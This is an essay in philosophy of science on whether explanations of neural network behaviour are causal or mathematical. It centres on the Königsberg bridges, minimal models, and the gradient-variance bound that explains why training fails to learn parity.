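Königsberg had seven bridges connecting four areas of land, and nobody ever managed a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Walkers who enter an area by one bridge have to leave by another, so an area needs an even number of bridges unless the walk starts or ends there. At most two areas can therefore have an odd number. In Königsberg all four did, since one had five bridges and the others had three each. Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, gives this as an example of a distinctively mathematical explanation. In a simpler example, a mother fails to share 23 whole strawberries equally among her three children because 23 is not divisible by 3.

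On Lange's account, the explanation relies on mathematical necessity, which is stronger than the necessity of natural laws, instead of on a cause. Even if the law of gravity had been different, 23 would still not be divisible by 3. The explanation also relies on ordinary facts, such as the number of strawberries, but Lange treats these as part of the task that the question is about.

An explanation can leave out causal detail and still be causal. Lange counts "the flask cracked because it held boiling water" as a causal explanation, even though it doesn't identify the molecules that started the crack.

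The flagpole problem arises here too. Suppose the mother shares her strawberries equally among the three children. We can deduce that she didn't have 23, but her success doesn't explain how many she had. Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, argue that Lange's account fails to capture this direction. According to *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020), Lange replied that the ordinary fact in a genuine explanation is understood to be part of the task, while the one in a reversed explanation is not. This makes the direction depend on what the questioner takes for granted, much as van Fraassen's answer to the flagpole problem did. A causal theorist can answer more simply that the mother had the strawberries before she tried to share them.

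### Explaining why details are irrelevant

Water and oil are made of different molecules, but both can flow through a pipe in the same pattern, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. Physicists can reproduce this pattern with a model in which particles hop around a grid of hexagons, though no real fluid looks like that. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that such a model explains the pattern because we can show that the details distinguishing it from real fluids are irrelevant to the large-scale behaviour.

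*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* describes the demonstration roughly as follows. Physicists consider a large space of possible systems and repeatedly replace small groups of neighbouring parts in each system with their average, which removes fine detail. Systems that end up at the same point belong to the same universality class, and whatever the averaging removed makes no difference to their shared behaviour. For fluids, the remaining features include conservation, locality (parts affect only their neighbours) and certain symmetries. A more familiar example is that the total of many dice and the number of heads in many coin tosses both roughly follow a bell curve, because adding up many independent results removes most of the differences between dice and coins.

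In a minimal model explanation, a proof that the details are irrelevant takes the place of a cause. Lange objected that if the grid model explains the fluid because both belong to the same class, then the fluid should also explain the model. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* replies that neither explains the other, and that the proof explains the pattern they share. This is a good reply, but it means we shouldn't expect a minimal model to explain by itself why a particular system did a particular thing. Rice (2020), in *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors*, gives the model a more modest role, arguing that scientists can use universality classes to justify explaining with an idealized model.

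### Models and what-if questions

Bokulich thinks that Bohr's model of the atom explains even though it is false, and treats the model itself as the explanans. As Grimsley and colleagues describe this account, a "justificatory step" has to connect the model to the phenomenon, and its details vary from case to case. That step also has to supply the direction of the explanation, because if a model resembles an atom, the atom also resembles the model.

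Alexander Reutlinger keeps Woodward's what-if questions but drops the requirement that the answers describe causes. Grimsley calls this a pluralist extension because it allows both causal and non-causal explanations. If Königsberg had had one more bridge between two of the areas with three bridges each, only two areas would have had an odd number of bridges, and the walk would have been possible. With 24 strawberries, the mother would have succeeded in dividing them equally. On this theory, the arrangement of the bridges and the number of strawberries explain the outcomes because the outcomes depend on them.

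What-if questions alone don't settle which fact explains which, as the pendulum example showed. Some philosophers answer that the explaining facts fix the fact they explain, but not the reverse. In the loan example, an income of 4 and a debt of 5 fix the score at 20, but a score of 20 could also come from an income of 5 and a debt of 6. Lange objects that ordinary causes don't always fit this pattern. If a stone broke a window, it may also be true that nobody would have thrown the stone had the window not broken.

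### Treating networks as mathematics

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that we should understand explanations of machine learning as mathematical rather than causal, because a trained network is a mathematical object. Engineers define it as a function and study it with mathematics. It is also software, which many philosophers regard as an abstract specification, since the same program can run on many computers and a faulty computer can fail to follow it. On this view, causes operate only in the computer that runs the network.

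Intervention experiments are still useful. Buijsman removes the word "cause" from Woodward's four conditions and finds that changes to a network's inputs or internal values can still satisfy them. Some difficulties with mathematical what-if questions also disappear, because we can run a network on a different input to find out what it would do. It is much harder to say what would follow if 23 were divisible by 3, and some philosophers appeal to impossible worlds to answer such questions.

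It is harder to show why the explanation runs from the inputs to the score and not the other way. A program that tells a loan applicant how to reach 25 points describes how her application would have differed if her score had been different. Buijsman accepts that such tools give true what-if statements in both directions. The suggested solution relies on the order of the steps. Any computer that runs the network has to calculate the score from the income and debt, and changing the score afterwards would not change the income.

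This works, but Buijsman says we can rely on the asymmetry of causation in the computers that run the program. The explanation then cites no causes, but its direction comes from causation. The disagreement with people who call networks causal systems therefore matters little in practice unless something breaks. If a memory fault makes the small four-input network answer 0 for (0, 0, 1, 1), the mathematics still gives 1, so only the fault explains the 0.

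The mathematical view is more useful for questions about many systems at once. Buijsman discusses a theorem about fairness that we can check for a simple case. Suppose half the applicants in one group would repay a loan, but only a fifth in another group would. A bank's network approves 80 per cent of those who would repay and 10 per cent of those who wouldn't, whichever group they belong to. It then approves

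0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45% of the first group, and

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24% of the second.

Let t be the approval rate for people who would repay and f the rate for those who wouldn't. The two groups have equal overall approval rates only if 0.5t + 0.5f = 0.2t + 0.8f, which means t = f. The network would then be as likely to approve people who won't repay as people who will. This explains why engineers keep running into the same trade-off with different networks. The order in which a program runs can't give this explanation its direction, because the theorem isn't about any particular program. Buijsman therefore accepts that different non-causal explanations get their direction from different sources.

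### Strawberries, bananas and models of models

Grimsley thinks non-causal explanations are more promising than causal ones but has doubts about them too. If we ask how a network distinguishes strawberries from bananas, the question is partly about its calculations and partly about the fruit. In the Königsberg bridge problem, we can see which bridge each line on the diagram stands for, but it is much less clear how a network's mathematics is connected to strawberries and bananas.

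This is a good objection to a purely mathematical explanation of why a classifier is right. Suppose a network labels red fruit "strawberry" and yellow fruit "banana". The mathematics can explain why it labels a red photograph "strawberry", but the network succeeds only because most strawberries in photographs are red and most bananas are yellow, which we can't learn from a theorem. As with Holmberg's tiger, the objection has less force if we only want to explain the label.

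Grimsley also doubts that models can explain networks in the way Bokulich describes, because the trained network is itself the model. Bohr's model can explain the hydrogen atom because they are different things, but a model can't explain itself. This rules out using the trained network as its own explanans, but a simpler model of the network could still explain it. Surrogates are one attempt, and theorists also study networks with a single hidden layer to learn about larger ones. Both approaches still require someone to provide the justificatory step.

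### A task that training cannot find

The small four-input network answers 1 when its input contains an even number of 1s. Whether a count is even or odd is called its parity. In a harder version of the task, the label depends only on the parity of the number of 1s among some secretly chosen inputs. The network has to learn the task from labelled examples.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks with one hidden layer to compute the parity of a chosen set of inputs. The hidden layer had ten times as many units as there were inputs, more than enough to compute the parity of any such set. Accuracy fell as the number of inputs grew, and at around 30 inputs the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

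The task isn't hard for every method. Each labelled example gives an equation about the secret set. For instance, if only the first two inputs are 1 and the label is "odd", exactly one of them is in the set. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that a computer can solve these equations by a standard method, and that the number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

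Training uses the examples differently. It adjusts the weights according to the gradient, which measures how the average error would change if each weight changed slightly. For half the squared error, the entry for one weight is

average of (output − label) × sensitivity,

where the sensitivity is how much the output changes, per unit, when the weight changes slightly. We can split this into two parts:

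average of (output × sensitivity) − average of (label × sensitivity).

The part of the gradient that contains the output is the same for every secret set, so the gradient depends on the set only through the part that contains the label.

With two inputs, there are four possible secret sets. Let the label be 1 for an even count and −1 for an odd one, and take a hidden unit whose activation is 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for the others. The sensitivity to the weight from this unit to the output equals the unit's activation:

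| Input | Label if the set is empty | First input only | Second input only | Both inputs | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of label × sensitivity | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | |

The squares of the four averages add up to 1/4, the average of the squared sensitivity. Pythagoras's theorem applies here because any two columns of labels agree on exactly half of the inputs, which makes them mathematically perpendicular, like the edges that meet at the corner of a room. If we measure how far a stick extends along each edge, the squares of those distances add up to the square of its length. So a stick can lie almost entirely along one edge, but it can't extend far along a billion perpendicular directions at once.

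With d inputs there are 2ᵈ possible secret sets, and the labels for any two of them are perpendicular. The squared averages for all the sets together can't exceed the average squared sensitivity, so on average each is at most that amount divided by 2ᵈ. When we add up the results for all the weights, we get the bound that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove:

variance of the gradient ≤ G² / 2ᵈ.

The variance measures how much the gradient differs from one secret set to another while the weights stay the same. G² is an upper limit on the average squared sensitivity, added up over all the weights. The table takes G to be 1:

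| Inputs | Possible secret sets | Typical difference in the gradient, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.03 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 0.00003 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 0.0000000000000009 |

Each extra input doubles the number of possible sets and so halves the bound on the variance. The typical difference is the square root of that bound, so it halves with every two extra inputs.

These numbers also suggest why training stalled at around 30 inputs. A program usually estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and with B random examples the estimate is typically off by about 1/√B. Making this error as small as the difference in the gradient would take about a billion examples, roughly as many as there are possible combinations of input values.

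### What makes a difference to the failure?

The proof doesn't use the number of layers in the network or how they are connected. These details can change G, but as the number of inputs grows, the bound shrinks at the same rate for any fixed G. The proof of the parity result therefore shows why the differences between networks hardly matter, which is what Batterman and Rice look for in an explanation of a shared pattern.

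The proof also shows that the task would be easier if there were fewer possible secret sets. If the network's designers knew that the set had exactly three members out of 30 inputs, there would be only 4,060 possible sets instead of a billion. The bound on the variance would rise to G²/4,060, so the gradient could differ much more from set to set.

Whether gradient training can learn parities depends on how it uses the gradients. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that training can learn them if it uses one example at a time and starts from specially constructed weights. With those weights, training imitates another learning algorithm, such as one that solves the equations given by the individual examples. Averaging over many examples hides these equations. If training uses the average over all examples and the gradients contain a modest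 amount of noise, it fails whatever the starting weights are.

The bound is also an average over secret sets, so it doesn't explain why training fails on one particular set. Shoshani and Shamir study this question for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They prove that if the starting weights follow a bell curve and training adds random noise at each step, the network learns almost nothing about any particular parity of many inputs, including the parity of all of them. The number of steps needed for real progress grows exponentially with the size of the set.

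How well does this fit the observed failures? The theorem holds after T steps with a probability of at least

1 − (T + 2 + a term that depends on the step size and noise) × e^(−s/18),

where s is the size of the set. When s is 30, this expression is negative from the fourth step onwards, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Its proof explains why the task becomes hopeless as the set grows, but its numbers don't explain why training already fails at 30 inputs.

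The starting weights can matter even with ordinary designs. According to *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024), a two-layer network can learn the parity of all or almost all of its inputs perfectly if its starting weights have the same size but random signs. With bell-curve weights, training by a similar method fails. The likely reason is that a unit with equal-sized weights works like a majority vote, and a majority vote of 31 inputs has a correlation of magnitude 0.14 with their parity. This doesn't contradict the bound, because a unit can correlate noticeably with one parity even if its average correlation over a billion parities is tiny.

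Labels for the intermediate steps also help a network learn parity. We can find the parity of a long list by going through it and recording at each point whether the count so far is odd. Each record is the parity of just two things, the previous record and the next input. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained only on final answers got 66 per cent of parities right with 8 inputs and 50 per cent with more. Those that learned to write out the steps got every answer right at all lengths up to 256. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that training in stages can also teach a transformer to find the parity of a secret set without writing out the steps.

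Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found something similar with pictures of sloping lines. The network received several pictures and was trained to output whether the number of downward slopes was odd. Training on the final answer alone got much slower as they added pictures, and eventually made no progress. The network learned faster when training also included a label for each picture.

The minimal-model approach might also apply to scaling laws, which are curves that describe how a model's error falls as engineers increase its size, data or computing power. If many different designs followed curves of the same shape, that would help engineers predict the next model's error. But unlike the proof for parity, it would not explain why the differences between designs don't matter.

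### Non-causal, or only abstract?

The bound explains well why networks of many different designs fail to learn parity in the same way. Networks can compute parity, but the bound limits what certain kinds of training can find. To explain why one network that failed to learn parity output "odd" for a particular list, we have to look at its weights, because the bound doesn't help.

Lange compares two ways to explain why different double pendulums, in which one pendulum hangs from another, all have at least four positions where they can rest. Calculating the forces on each double pendulum separately makes the shared property look like a coincidence. A single mathematical argument covers every double pendulum and shows that the property is no coincidence. The parity bound does the same for networks by explaining why further training runs should fail too, which separate explanations of a hundred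 failed runs would not do.

A defender of causal explanation can reply that the bound is about a causal process. During training, the labels affect the gradient, and the gradient changes the weights. We could intervene by replacing one secret set with another while keeping the weights and inputs fixed, and the gradient would hardly change. In Woodward's terms, the fact that this intervention makes so little difference is information about causes, even if it leaves out the chips and electrical signals.

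Both descriptions are right about part of the explanation. The gradient hardly depends on the secret set because so many sets have perpendicular labels, a mathematical fact that would hold under any laws of physics. But to explain why a real training run failed, we also need the causal fact that its program changed the weights according to that gradient. On Lange's account, we could treat the training method as part of the task, just as we treat the rule against cutting the strawberries. This is reasonable if we are asking why the method fails. An engineer who wants to know why her own network failed has no reason to take the method for granted, because she could have trained the network on the intermediate steps, and it might then have learned the task.
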